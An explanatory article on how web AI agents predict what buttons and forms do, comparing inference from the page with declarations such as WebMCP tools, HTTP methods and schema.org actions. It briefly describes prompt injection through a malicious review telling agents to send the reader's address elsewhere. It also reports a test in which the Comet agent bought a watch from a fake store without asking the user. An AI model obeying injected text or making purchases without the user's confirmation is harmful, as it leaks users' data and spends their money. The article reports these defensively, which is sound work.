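# Actions declared by websites to AI agents, and actions inferred from the screen

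## What an agent has to know before it acts on a website

An AI agent for the web is a system, usually built around a large language model, that operates websites on a user's behalf. It reads a page, clicks a button or fills in a form, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, counts Perplexity's Comet browser, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome among such agents, and notes that they often work in sessions where the user has already logged in. In those sessions, a site treats the agent's click as the user's own. Before each click, the agent needs some idea of what the click will do. It can infer this from the page, or the site's operators can state it in a machine-readable form. Browser makers and security researchers disagree about how far to rely on either.

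Suppose an online shop's cart page has three buttons of the same size and colour. "View cart" lists the goods, "Save cart" stores that list in the customer's account for later, and "Continue with cart" charges the card on file and dispatches the order. A regular customer knows this from last time, but an agent on its first visit has only the labels and what it has learned from other shops, where "Continue" often just leads to a page for checking the order. Before it clicks, the agent needs to know what each button does in this shop.

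### Three views of the page

An agent can read a page as a picture (the screenshot), as code (the DOM), or as an outline (the accessibility tree), and many agents combine them. Iqbal points out that none of these was made for agents, because the screenshot is for people, the DOM is for scripts, and the accessibility tree is for assistive technology such as screen readers.

The screenshot is a picture of the page as the browser draws it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) places OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Anthropic and Google among the agents that work from screenshots. The model looks at the picture and chooses a point to click. It can see what a person sees, including wording, colour, position and which elements cover others. It cannot see the address behind a link or the code behind a button, and it has to scroll to find out what is further down.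 Small targets are also a problem. Vardanyan, who founded a company that runs such an agent, found in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) that vision models were unreliable on calendar widgets where each day is a cell 24 pixels wide. On the shop's page, the screenshot gives the agent only three labels in a row.

The DOM (document object model) is the browser's structured model of every element on the page, which scripts use to read and change the page. It lets an agent see that "View cart" is a link and where the link leads, as well as things that the page hides from people. This detail makes the DOM long. Vardanyan shows a single text box, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. An element's type also does not determine what the element does. A plain `<div>`, the generic box of HTML, becomes a button once a developer gives it the right attribute and attaches a script, and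 the script determines what the button does. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw most of their interface on a canvas, a blank drawing surface, so the DOM has no separate elements for the things a user clicks.

The accessibility tree is the browser's summary of the page's roles, names and states. It draws partly on ARIA, HTML attributes that developers use to tell assistive technology what an element is. Vardanyan's text box takes up only two lines in the tree, a heading and a required text box with its label. But the summary omits information that an agent needs to predict what an action will do. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test environment for web agents, shows one wiki page in all three forms. Where the HTML has a link with its address, the tree has only the word "link", a name, and the notes "clickable" and "visible". *Region4Web* (2026) restores the address for links that have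 no name, because the agent would otherwise have no information about them. Iqbal describes a worse case, in which a form contains hidden fields that are absent from the tree but that the browser still submits. If the shop's "Continue" button differs from "Save" only by a hidden field that means "charge now", an agent that reads the tree cannot tell that "Continue" triggers a charge.

The tree's quality also depends on the developer's work. Vardanyan reports unlabeled buttons in well-known form builders, and pages where a dialog covers other controls but the tree lists all of them as if they were equally available.

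### What the server does after the click

Even an agent that combined all three views without error could not see the code that runs on a website's server. For example, a click on "Continue with cart" sends a request to the shop's server, and the server charges the card. The agent can see the button and perhaps the script that sends the request, but it has to guess what the server will do.

Kang and colleagues built a test site in which two pages have the same layout, the same input field and the same "submit" button, but only one of the buttons submits anything. They wanted to see how different agents behave so that they could recognise them from the server's side, not to measure the agents' skill. An agent that works from pixels cannot tell from the screen which button works.

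In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a visible label could refer to several elements with different outcomes on Gitea, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They treated two clicks as the same if they produced the same result, wherever on the screen they landed. They ran a program that clicked about a thousand points on each of 94 pages and recorded whether each click opened a page, sent a request that could change data, opened a dialog, changed the page or did nothing. From the visible labels they made 3,586 instructions of the form "click the link with this text". In 193 cases, several elements fitted the instruction and all had the same outcome, so the model could choose any of them. In 301 cases, about 8%, several elements fitted but led to different outcomes, and the three models they tested did poorly on these however the clicks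 were scored. A real user's request would contain more context than a bare label, so the 8% measures how ambiguous labels are on one site and is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong.

The program had to cancel every request that could have altered the server, to keep the site intact for the next click. It could therefore record that a button sends a request, and to which address, but not what the server would have done with it. An agent in the shop knows roughly as much before it clicks "Continue with cart".

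An agent could click and then check what happened. This is fine for "View cart" but too late for "Continue with cart", and the check can be wrong. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots, with software that compares the page before and after each click and reports any difference to the model. At first the comparison missed frames, which are pages inside the page. When a click inside a frame worked, the software reported no detectable change, and the model abandoned an action that had succeeded. The bug was fixed, but shops often embed their payment forms in such frames, and an agent that wrongly believes a payment has failed may well try again.

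### Inference, declaration and consequence

In all these cases, the agent uses *inference*, which means it works out for itself what an action does, based on the screen, the code or both. A *declaration* is a machine-readable statement by the site of what one of its actions is, needs or does. A *side effect* is any change an action causes beyond returning information, such as a charge, a deletion or a sent message.

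By this definition "Save cart" also has a side effect, because the shop now stores a new list, but users wouldn't want an agent to stop and ask about that. A *consequential action* is one whose side effects the user would want to approve first because they are costly or hard to undo. *Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding* (2025), a test of how well models read web pages, draws a similar line for what it calls safety-critical controls. It counts permanently deleting an account and confirming a non-refundable payment, but not logging out or anything the user can reverse in one step. It includes buttons with ambiguous labels such as "reset" or "archive" only if their wording or context makes plain that the result is permanent. This rule is sensible for a test that needs an agreed answer key, but it leaves out the buttons that are dangerous for an agent, whose results are permanent without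 anything on the page showing it.

A site can declare three things about an action: that it exists, what inputs it needs, and what it changes. For "Continue with cart", the site could declare that there is an action called "place order", that it needs a delivery address, and that it charges £74 to the stored card and the customer can cancel within an hour. The agent would learn about the charge only from the third declaration.

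Most proposals describe which actions exist and what inputs they take better than they describe what the actions change. The best known is WebMCP, a browser interface through which a page registers *tools*, which are named functions that an agent can call instead of clicking. In an April 2026 copy of the draft, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* requires a name and a description for every tool and provides a detailed format for inputs. Its only label for effects is an optional *hint* that a tool is read-only. Nothing enforces the hint, and the browser assumes the tool is not read-only if the developer leaves it out. More labels have since been added, and Freshman.tech's September 2026 guide, *WebMCP*, mentions a few safety annotations, all optional.

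In the April version, the shop's "View cart" button is read-only, while "Save cart" and "Continue with cart" are not. The read-only hint gives the agent no way to tell those two apart. A careful developer would explain the difference in the free-text description, but the format does not require it. The example tool in Brosset's *AI agents and the web*, an early presentation of the proposal, shows what a normal developer is likely to write. It adds an item to a to-do list and has a name, a one-line description and one required input, but no information about whether the user can remove the item afterwards.

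### The oldest declaration on the web

Sites and browsers were declaring the effects of actions to each other long before there were agents. Every request a browser sends over HTTP, the web's protocol, begins with a *method*, a single word that names the kind of action requested. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), also known as RFC 9110, defines two properties of methods that matter here.

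A method is **safe** if it is defined as essentially read-only, so the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. A method is **idempotent** if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect on the server as sending it once.

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | A copy of what is at this address | Yes | Yes |
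| POST | That the server process the enclosed data in its own way | No | No |
| DELETE | That the server remove what is at this address | No | Yes |

DELETE shows why safety and idempotence are separate properties. It changes something, so it is not safe, but it is idempotent because deleting something twice leaves the server in the same state as deleting it once. If a connection drops before the reply arrives, a client may repeat a GET or a DELETE. It should not automatically repeat a POST unless it can tell that repetition is harmless or that the original request never took effect, because two POSTs from "Continue with cart" may create two orders.

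Both definitions cover only what the client asked for. A server may write a log entry on each GET, and following an advertisement's link is a safe request even though it often charges the advertiser. Fielding reasons that the client did not request these side effects and so cannot be held accountable for them. "Safe" is therefore partly a rule about blame, since an agent that sent only GET requests could still set off a side effect, but under the standard the fault would lie with the site.

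The standard also addresses the problem of the three buttons. Software that presents possible actions to a user should distinguish safe methods from unsafe ones, so that the user can know an action is unsafe before the request is sent. An older edition, Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, reminded programmers that their software "represents the user" and should alert the user to actions of unexpected significance.

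The method is still a coarse guide for agents. "View cart" would be a GET, but the other two would normally both be POSTs, so the method usually wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would WebMCP's read-only hint. Plenty of POSTs are also harmless, since developers use the method for searches whose terms are too long to fit in an address. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that maintains HTTP, accordingly listed POST as only "potentially" unsafe and proposed a new method, QUERY, for requests that carry data and change nothing. The agent also may not see the method before it acts. A form's method is in the HTML and an ordinary link implies GET, but when a script sends the request, the method appears only when the script runs.

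Nothing forces a server to comply, either. Fielding makes the owner of the address responsible, and gives the example of editing software with links that end in "page?do=delete". If the server deletes a page in response to a plain GET, any program that follows every link on the site, as search engines do, will delete the pages. The standard says the owner must disable this. But MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference for web developers, notes that the web server software cannot enforce the rule and only the application behind it can follow it. Some sites break the rule, more often through carelessness than on purpose.

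### Four positions

The HTTP method has lasted because it is a single word that every request must include. People have taken four approaches to giving agents more information than the method conveys.

- The page itself should register its actions as tools. This is the WebMCP position, and Brosset's argument for it is that the developer then chooses what agents can do and how to describe it.
- The site should publish its actions outside the visible page, either as schema.org actions (a shared vocabulary for describing web content to machines) or in a manifest, a file at a known address that describes the site's services.
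- Developers should write better HTML and ARIA, so that the views which people and screen readers already depend on serve agents as well.
- The judgement should stay with the agent and the browser. Iqbal argues that the browser already knows a link navigates and a form submits, and that it can hand such facts to the agent's software without the site's help. He does not want to depend on sites, because they have been slow to adopt even established security mechanisms.

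An agent can use both actions a website declares and actions it infers from the screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a trade-off between explicit meaning and reach. A declared function comes with a description and defined inputs, while a mouse pointer can reach almost any control on any site but gives the agent much less information about it. Zhu and Cai propose that agents use declared functions where those are good enough and the screen where they are not, with the same checks on both.

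The four disagree mostly on two points: whether declarations would make consequential actions predictable, given that the formats so far are weakest in the part that describes changes, and whether sites can be trusted to declare honestly. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers built a fake Walmart store and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking. Even if the store had accurately declared its "buy" button, including the price and the card it would charge, the user would still have lost the money.

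## The case for letting pages register their actions as tools

The developer who built the "Continue with cart" button knows that it charges the card on file, but a visiting agent does not. The engineers who propose WebMCP conclude that developers should state what their controls do in a form agents can read. They are developing the proposal in the Web Machine Learning Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards. One of the draft's three editors works at Microsoft and the other two at Google.

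### What the developer knows

Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, describes two ways for an agent to use a button or a form field. The agent can examine the element to work out its purpose, or "the website declares the element's purpose, so it's used as intended". Google expects declaring to be more reliable, because a task done by clicking can take many steps and the agent has to interpret the page at each one. If an agent chose correctly at 95% of steps and a single wrong choice ruined the task, it would complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks. With a tool, the agent chooses which function to call and what to enter, and the site's code does the rest. The agent can still get those choices wrong, and Google's page gives no measurements to support the claimed gain in accuracy.

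Some controls are hard for an agent even when it understands the task. Vardanyan's vision models, for example, were unreliable on calendars with tiny cells. For these, Chrome for Developers suggests a `date_pick` tool, which could take the date as text. It also suggests a `submit_application` tool whose inputs make clear whether a form wants a full name or separate first and last names. Both tools would help an agent enter the right information, but neither example covers what happens after the site receives it.

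The proposal also tries to make it easy for websites to declare tools. AI applications can already get tools from servers through a common protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but a business that uses it has to run an MCP server alongside its website. With WebMCP, the tools are JavaScript functions in the page, so the business needs no extra server. Nolan, Walderman and Lee (2025) published an early version on Microsoft Edge's site in July 2025, and the work then moved to the W3C group. Brosset (2026) explains in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* that the page only supplies the functions. The browser translates them into MCP's format and communicates with the agent. If MCP changes, browser makers can update the translation and websites will keep working.

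How much work this takes depends on the site's code. If one function already books a table, the new tool can call the same function as the button. If the booking logic is scattered through the code that draws the page, the developer has to reorganise it or write it twice. Google's engineers list this duplication as a risk in their notice of the WebMCP trial, posted on Chromestatus, the site that tracks new Chrome features. They hope most tools will be thin wrappers around existing code.

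WebMCP's supporters also want the user to be able to watch what the agent does. A WebMCP tool runs in the page the user has open, whereas an MCP server can change the user's account when no page is open. The Web Machine Learning Community Group presents this shared page as a way for the user to keep control. The benefit depends on the developer, though, because a tool can send a request to the server without changing anything on the screen.

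In *Question about WebMCP and declarative API*, Camden (2026) asked Google's team why agents need more than the labels and field names already in HTML forms. François Beaufort, who writes Chrome's WebMCP documentation, replied that the browser infers as much as it can from standard HTML, and that the extra descriptions provide a "contract for interaction" that makes the agent less likely to invent things. At the WebML Community Group's call on 20 August, recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the chair, Anssi Kostiainen, called "more HTML semantics" a different and complementary problem. On this view, an agent would learn from better HTML that a field is a required date, and from WebMCP what the developer built the whole form to do.

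Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*. They argue that researchers keep adapting agents to pages made for people, whether through screenshots, long DOM trees or calls that bypass the page, and run into difficulties with all of these. They propose an *Agentic Web Interface*, a website interface that developers design for agents from the start. It should be standardised, safe, centred on the people it serves, suited to agents in how it represents the site, inexpensive to host and easy for developers to build. WebMCP fits parts of this description, since it offers one format for all sites and reuses their existing code. But this is a position paper, which sets goals for such an interface and does not test one.

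### A tool for booking a table

A page registers a tool by calling `registerTool`. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document the current version of this function for Chrome. A restaurant could use it as follows:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'book_table',
  description: 'Book a table. Charges a £20 deposit to the card ' +
    'on file, refundable until 24 hours before the booking.',
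  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      date: { type: 'string', description: 'Date as YYYY-MM-DD' },
      time: { type: 'string', enum: ['18:00', '19:30', '21:00'] },
      guests: { type: 'number', description: 'Number of people' }
    },
    required: ['date', 'time', 'guests']
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (booking, { signal }) => {
    const reply = await fetch('/bookings', {
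      method: 'POST',
      body: JSON.stringify(booking),
      signal
    });
    return reply.ok ? 'Table booked.' : 'Booking refused.';
  }
});
```

The agent uses the `name` to call the tool and the `description` to decide whether it is the right one. This description mentions the deposit and the refund deadline only because the imaginary developer chose to include them. Klepper and Beaufort's own example, a tool named `book_flight`, has the description "Book a flight for the user with confirmed flight details" and takes a flight ID and a number of passengers as inputs. Neither the description nor the inputs include the price or whether the customer can get the money back.

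The `inputSchema` lists the inputs in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing data. From this one, an agent can see that it must supply a date, a time and a number of guests, and that the restaurant has three sittings.

The browser does not check a tool's description against its `execute` function, the code that runs when an agent calls the tool. Under the April draft of WebMCP, the browser checks at registration that the name and description are not empty and that the schema can be converted to text. The name must also be unique on the page, no longer than 128 characters, and made up of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. If the restaurant raises its deposit to £30 and forgets to update the description, the tool still registers.

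The `annotations` hold the hints, of which Chrome now has four:

| Hint | What "true" means | What an agent or browser can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads information | Call the tool without asking the user |
| `consequentialHint` | The tool does something significant or irreversible, such as moving money | Ask the user to confirm first |
| `untrustedContentHint` | The result includes text the site does not vouch for, such as reviews | Treat the result with extra care |
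| `debugging` | The tool is for developers who are testing the site | Leave it out when helping ordinary users |

The untrusted-content hint is a defence against *prompt injection*, in which an AI model wrongly treats text in a page or tool as an instruction. For example, a customer could write a review that tells agents to send the reader's address to that customer. The hint warns the agent that a tool's result may contain such text.

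All four hints are optional and default to false. This default is cautious for the read-only hint but not for the consequential one. Klepper and Beaufort show a to-do list tool whose developer set only the read-only and untrusted-content hints. A script that looks up this tool still gets all four hints, with the consequential one set to false. An agent that reads this cannot tell whether the developer judged the tool harmless or never thought about it.

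### From discovery to result

Suppose a user is logged in to the restaurant's site and asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday at half past seven. The agent has to open the site before it can find the tool, which Chrome for Developers lists as a limitation of WebMCP. An agent that runs as a browser extension or as part of the page then calls `getTools`, which returns each tool's name, description, inputs and hints, and the address of the site that registered it. The page can add and remove tools as the user moves around, and the browser signals each change so that the agent can request a new list.

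The agent's language model compares the request with the descriptions, chooses `book_table` and turns the user's words into a date, the time `19:30` and the number 4. Since the tool has a hint marking it as consequential, a careful agent would ask the user to confirm. The agent then calls `executeTool` with the tool and the inputs.

The browser runs the function in the page that the user has open. The function sends a request to the restaurant's server, and the browser attaches the cookies that identify the user. The agent never has to handle a password, and the server treats the booking as if the user had clicked the button. A tool can therefore do anything the user could do on that site, including spend money from a stored card.

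Either the user or the agent can cancel the call while the function is running. The function receives the cancellation through `signal`, and the request stops waiting for a reply. Cancelling does not undo anything, so if the request had already reached the server, the restaurant may have booked the table and taken the deposit. An agent that then tries again may book a second table, because the request is a POST, which is not idempotent.

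When the function finishes, the agent receives its return value, which here is a short sentence. A tool can therefore report the outcome directly, which is an advantage over working from the screen, where the agent in *WebFovea* gave up on an action that had worked. The quality of the report depends on the tool's code, and this tool would be more useful if it returned a booking reference that the agent could look up later. When a call opens a new page, the agent may receive an empty result and have to read the page to find out what happened.

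In its advice on tool security, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description and about 1,500 for each result, to keep tools within agents' own limits. The restaurant's description uses about a fifth of the 500 characters, which leaves plenty of room for a price and a refund rule.

### Forms as tools

Developers can also turn an existing HTML form into a tool without writing a function. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, describe two attributes that do this, one for the name and one for the description:

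```html
<form toolname="book_table" action="/bookings"
      tooldescription="Book a table. Takes a £20 deposit.">
```

The browser builds the list of inputs from the form's fields. When an agent calls the tool, the browser moves the focus to the form, fills it in and leaves it on the screen for the user to click "Submit". The browser submits the form itself only if the developer has added the `toolautosubmit` attribute. In the JavaScript version of WebMCP, the function runs as soon as the agent calls it, unless the agent, the browser or the developer's code asks the user first. Klepper and Beaufort describe no form attribute for the read-only or consequential hints, so if a form submits itself, the developer can warn the agent only in the form's description.

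The browser marks the submission as `agentInvoked` so that the site can tell an agent filled in the form. The page's script can then send a result directly to the agent without loading a new page. By default, the browser also draws a dashed outline around the form and its submit button, which helps the user see where the agent has been working.

A form tool also inherits any faults in the form's HTML. Klepper and Beaufort's sample form, for contacting customer support, has a text box labelled "First Name". The browser should use that label as the input's description, but the list of inputs they print has no description there, probably because the label refers to an `id` that the text box doesn't have. This common mistake also hides the label from screen readers. The HTML marks only the choice of topic as required, so an agent could send the request without the customer's name.

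*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) presents VOIX, a framework that relies on HTML even more and adds two elements to it. A `<tool>` element gives an action's name, description and inputs. When an agent calls the tool, the browser extension that runs VOIX notifies the page's own script, which does the work. A `<context>` element holds text about the current state of the page, such as which table the user has selected, and the page's script keeps it up to date. With WebMCP, a developer would normally provide this information through a read-only tool, which an agent would have to call to get it. VOIX also keeps the user's conversation away from the site. The agent communicates with the user and the company that provides the model, and the site receives only the calls to its tools.

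### Who asks the user

The April draft gave tools a way to involve the user partway through a call. The browser passed each `execute` function an object with a method named `requestUserInteraction`. The restaurant's function could use it to show a dialog, such as "Take a £20 deposit from your card?", and continue only if the user agreed. The draft left out the steps the browser should follow when a function called this method, with a note to fill them in later.

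Members of the group disagreed about this method at their 14 May meeting (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). Ben VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user would always see the request, and worried that an abusive site could make requests repeatedly. Victor Huang thought it wrong to push developers towards the method, since the user may already have settled the matter with the agent and shouldn't have to confirm it again in a dialog the site had to build.

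Brandon Walderman raised a different problem that arises when the user is not looking at the page. In his example, an agent orders a product through a single tool, and the page shows the user a form partway through. The user fills it in, and the agent sees only the final result. This works when the user and the agent are in the same browser window. But Cloudflare, for instance, has added experimental WebMCP support to a browser that runs on its servers without a screen. There, the agent would have to pass the form's questions to the user through some other channel, and the method does not give the agent enough information to do so. The group agreed to work out a concrete design for such cases.

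The status of `requestUserInteraction` has since become unclear. Klepper and Beaufort's October documentation of the JavaScript version does not mention it, and the `execute` function now receives a cancellation signal instead of the object that contained the method in the April draft. Chrome's security advice, updated in September, still refers to the method as part of the draft. A developer who wants the user to confirm a booking can set the consequential hint and leave the question to the agent or browser, or show an ordinary dialog from the page's own code. If a developer does both, the user may have to confirm twice, a problem W3C (2025) noted in its minutes the previous December.

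### Tools in embedded frames

Many pages contain frames from other companies, such as advertisements, maps and payment forms. Without a restriction, an advertisement on the restaurant's page could register its own `book_table` tool. WebMCP restricts registration by *origin*, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, which browsers already use to separate sites. The page and frames from the same origin can register tools. A frame from another origin can do so only if the page's developer adds `allow="tools"` to the frame.

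Scripts in the page do not automatically see the tools that such a frame registers. The frame's developer has to list, in a setting named `exposedTo`, the origins that may use a tool, and a script looking for the tool has to ask for the frame's origin by name. The group modelled this on `postMessage`, an existing function that lets frames from different sites exchange messages. Reilly Grant pointed out at the May meeting that listing tools across frames matters for agents that run inside a page, not for agents that come with the browser.

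If a shop's payment form sits in a payment company's frame, the permission rule requires both companies to cooperate before an agent can use tools for the whole purchase. The rule applies only to frames, so it does not cover scripts that a page loads directly from other companies, as many pages do for chat windows or visitor statistics. These scripts run with the page's own permissions and could register tools in the site's name.

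### The state of the draft and the trials

WebMCP is not a W3C standard. The group publishes it as a Draft Community Group Report and notes on the document itself that it is not on the path to becoming a standard. Kostiainen (2026) reported that the group had established the draft by its meeting of 5 February. The interface changed a good deal between the April draft and Chrome's October documentation:

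| | Draft, April 2026 | Chrome's documentation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the functions are | `navigator.modelContext` | `document.modelContext` |
| What a script can do with tools | Register them | Register, list and call them |
| Hints | Read-only | Read-only, consequential, untrusted content, debugging |
| What `execute` receives besides the inputs | An object for asking the user | A cancellation signal |

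The security and privacy section of the April draft was empty. In May the group asked for early reviews from W3C's privacy and security groups and from its Technical Architecture Group, which examines how new proposals fit the web as a whole. By the 20 August call, neither the privacy group nor the Technical Architecture Group had formally responded, and a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how, existed only as a draft. Dominic Farolino told the group that security was one of the biggest sticking points, partly because newcomers confuse WebMCP with other features. According to the company blog MCP Playground, a newer draft is dated 26 August and more than 100 issues are open.

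Chrome is testing WebMCP in an *origin trial*, in which sites sign up to use an unfinished feature with real visitors. According to Google's notice on Chromestatus, from about May, the trial covers Chrome 149 to 156, and the team estimated that WebMCP would ship in version 157. Developers can also switch WebMCP on in their own copy of Chrome. There is less information about Microsoft Edge, but Lumar, a company that checks websites, lists WebMCP as an experimental setting from version 147.

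Other browser makers have shown less support. Google's notice reported no signal from Mozilla's or Apple's browser engines, but WebKit, Apple's engine, has since opposed the proposal. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* records a negative position from at least one browser vendor and considers the interface very unlikely to become available in all major browsers in its current form. Google's engineers regard this risk as low because they see WebMCP as an addition to what browser extensions can do, and so expect users of other browsers to lose little. That does little to reassure web developers, who would be writing tools that only some of their visitors' browsers could use.

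The interface is also still awkward. Klepper and Beaufort's documentation shows scripts passing a tool's inputs to `executeTool` as an object. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* warns that this fails in Chrome 153 and that agents have to pass text instead, at least until Chrome 155. Few sites used the form-based version by June 2026, when Web Platform DX's *Form-associated WebMCP attributes* put its use at about 0.000% of page loads. That figure excludes tools registered with JavaScript. Upstash's *WebMCP Opens Your Website to Agents* reports that ChatGPT's desktop app can call such tools in its built-in browser.

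### Shopify's tools

Two engineers from Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, joined the W3C group in February, according to W3C (2026). On 5 August, Shopify announced in *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) that it had added tools to every shop built with Liquid, its template language, and to a preview version of Hydrogen, its framework for custom-built shops. Shop owners did not have to install or configure anything. Declaring tools this way takes less work per shop, since one company can write a single set of descriptions for all of them. The descriptions are also easier to keep accurate, because Shopify's cart tools call the same functions that apps already use to change the cart.

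An agent could use the August tools to search the catalogue, show a product, change the cart and open the customer's order history. The only checkout tool, `proceed_to_checkout`, took the shopper to the checkout page, and none of the tools could pay or place an order. An agent that also operates the screen could still press the "Pay" button on that page.

Shopify has since extended the tools into the checkout, where a different set replaces the storefront's. One of them, `update_checkout`, changes the contact details, delivery, discount codes and payment. Another, `complete_checkout`, places the order "after the buyer confirms it". Shopify now relies on the shopper's confirmation to prevent unwanted purchases. In August it left out the final step instead.

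The description of Shopify's `update_cart` tool shows why declarations need care. The tool sets the cart to exactly the items the agent sends, so an agent that wants to add a pair of socks and sends only the socks will remove everything else. A person who clicks "Add to cart" runs no such risk. Shopify's documentation explains that the tool replaces the cart's contents, and the tool makes no change if the shopper has altered the cart since the agent last read it.

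The tools do not cover every purchase. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* excludes, among others, sales between businesses, checkouts embedded in other pages and carts with goods from another shop. In these cases the shopper has to finish on the page. An agent in the browser also has no tool to cancel a checkout, although Shopify offers one to agents that connect through its MCP server. Shopify recommends this server for shopping agents because it lets them create and complete a checkout without depending on the buyer's browser. It advises using the WebMCP checkout tools only when the agent is already working in that browser.

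## The case for publishing actions outside the page

An agent can use a WebMCP tool only after opening the page that registers it. But a restaurant that takes bookings online already runs a server that accepts them. It could describe that service in a file at a fixed address, or offer it to agents through a separate server, so an agent could book a table without loading the booking page.

Two members of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) argued in this direction on 13 July 2026, according to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of the group's review of WebMCP. Brian Kardell thought WebMCP had more in common with *web services*, which are operations that a server offers to other programs, than with MCP. He didn't object to sites advertising their web services, but he pointed out that ways of describing them already existed, and he called WebMCP "upside-down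 in terms of architecture". Marcos Cáceres described an alternative in which a website links to a definition of its MCP server, where an agent would find the operations and work "independently of the UI". He also warned against dividing the web into parts, which his alternative could do too if agents get functions that the page doesn't have. The group has not adopted either view.

### Tools on the server

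In *The WebMCP False Economy*, Chawla argues that a site willing to build anything for agents should build an MCP server. With an MCP server, the same team writes the service and its description in the same codebase, so "the tool contract and the tool are the same thing". He considers a WebMCP tool a copy of something the server already does. If developers change the page and forget to update the copy, no automatic check catches the mismatch, and an agent may act on the old description before anyone notices.

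Chawla applies this even to cases where he admits that a declaration helps. In an insurance claim form, the questions on the third page can depend on an answer from the first. The accessibility tree shows each page as a flat set of controls, so the agent can't see the rule that connects the questions to the earlier answer. The insurer's server needs the rule to process the claim, and he would have the insurer publish it from there.

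Chawla overstates how well publishing actions on a server keeps their descriptions accurate. Developers write an MCP tool's description as free text, just as they do with WebMCP, so a restaurant that raises its deposit can forget to update the text on its server too. Chawla mentions that Stripe, the payments company, needed heavy automation to keep its documentation correct through more than 100 breaking changes, and Stripe's interface is a server interface of the kind he recommends. A WebMCP tool need not duplicate existing code either, since Shopify's cart tools call functions that apps already use. His argument is stronger for changes to the page's design, which can break a tool that depends on the page's code but not one on a server.

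Some actions never reach a server. On a call with the TAG on 3 August, Dominic Farolino, one of WebMCP's proponents at Google, said developers want tools for actions such as filtering the items on a page and adding an overlay in a picture editor. He was explaining why HTML forms are too limited, but these actions would also be hard to handle on a server, because an unsaved picture may exist only in the user's browser.

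### Schema.org actions

Google and several other companies manage the schema.org vocabulary. A cinema can use it to mark up film titles, and a shop to mark up prices. Sites usually put the markup in the page's HTML, in a block that the browser doesn't display, so a program can read it with one request and no clicks. Schema.org added actions in 2014, and its guide, *Potential Actions*, explains how a site describes an action that a visitor could take.

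Each action has a type, such as `WatchAction`, `SearchAction`, `ReviewAction` or `BuyAction`. The same types describe past events and future possibilities, so the `actionStatus` property distinguishes an action that someone could take from one that is in progress, complete or failed. The site attaches the action to a thing through the `potentialAction` property, and that thing becomes the action's object. For example, if a film's `potentialAction` is a `WatchAction`, the visitor can watch the film.

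The action's `target` is where the program goes to perform it, and it can be an ordinary link. If the program has to send data or open an app, the site instead uses an `EntryPoint`, which can specify the HTTP method, the request and response formats, and the app that should handle the action. The address in an `EntryPoint` is a *URL template*, an address with blanks. For a site search, the template might be `/search?q={q}`, and the program replaces `{q}` with the user's search terms.

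A property ending in `-input` is one that the program must or may fill in, and a property ending in `-output` is one that the completed action will contain. The site can also set limits on an input, such as a maximum length, a smallest and largest value, or a pattern that the text must match. These limits copy those in HTML forms, and a developer can write them in a short form that resembles HTML.

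The restaurant from the previous section could describe its bookings like this, with the full web address in place of `/bookings`:

```json
{
  "@type": "Restaurant",
  "name": "The Corner Table",
  "potentialAction": {
    "@type": "ReserveAction",
    "target": {
      "@type": "EntryPoint",
      "urlTemplate": "/bookings",
      "httpMethod": "POST",
      "encodingType": "application/ld+json",
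      "contentType": "application/ld+json"
    },
    "result": {
      "@type": "FoodEstablishmentReservation",
      "startTime-input": "required",
      "partySize-input": "required min=1 max=8",
      "reservationId-output": "required"
    }
  }
}
```

An agent would send a POST request with a start time and a party of four. The restaurant's server would reply with the same action, marked complete, and a reservation number. The agent could use this number to look up the booking later, which the WebMCP version of the tool didn't allow.

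An agent can work out some of the action's side effects from the markup. The type and the result show that the restaurant will hold a table, and the method shows that the request is not safe in HTTP's sense. Types also have an advantage over free text, because an agent's programmers could tell it to ask the user before any `BuyAction`, and the rule would work on every site that used the type correctly. In the online shop, the rule would separate "Continue with cart" from "Save cart", which WebMCP's read-only hint can't do.

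The £20 deposit is harder to express. The restaurant could enter £20 in Schema.org's property for the total price of a reservation, but an agent could not tell from it that the restaurant takes the money immediately from a stored card. *Potential Actions* has no term for whether an action can be undone or whether the user should confirm it. If the restaurant offered a `CancelAction` for the booking, an agent would learn that cancelling is possible, but not that the user loses the deposit by cancelling in the last 24 hours. The developer would have to put that rule in a free-text description.

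Millions of sites use this markup, but mostly for actions of little consequence. Schema.org's page for the property, *urlTemplate*, reports its use on more than 10 million domains, based on Google's index in August 2026. According to Lumar's *schema:Action*, most sites with a `potentialAction` have only a standard `SearchAction` that their publishing software added by default. For example, Yoast's *Schema piece*, the specification of a widely used search-optimisation plugin, calls for the software to add a `SearchAction` to any site that has an internal search. A search changes nothing on the server, so an agent could safely have tried the most commonly declared action without the markup.

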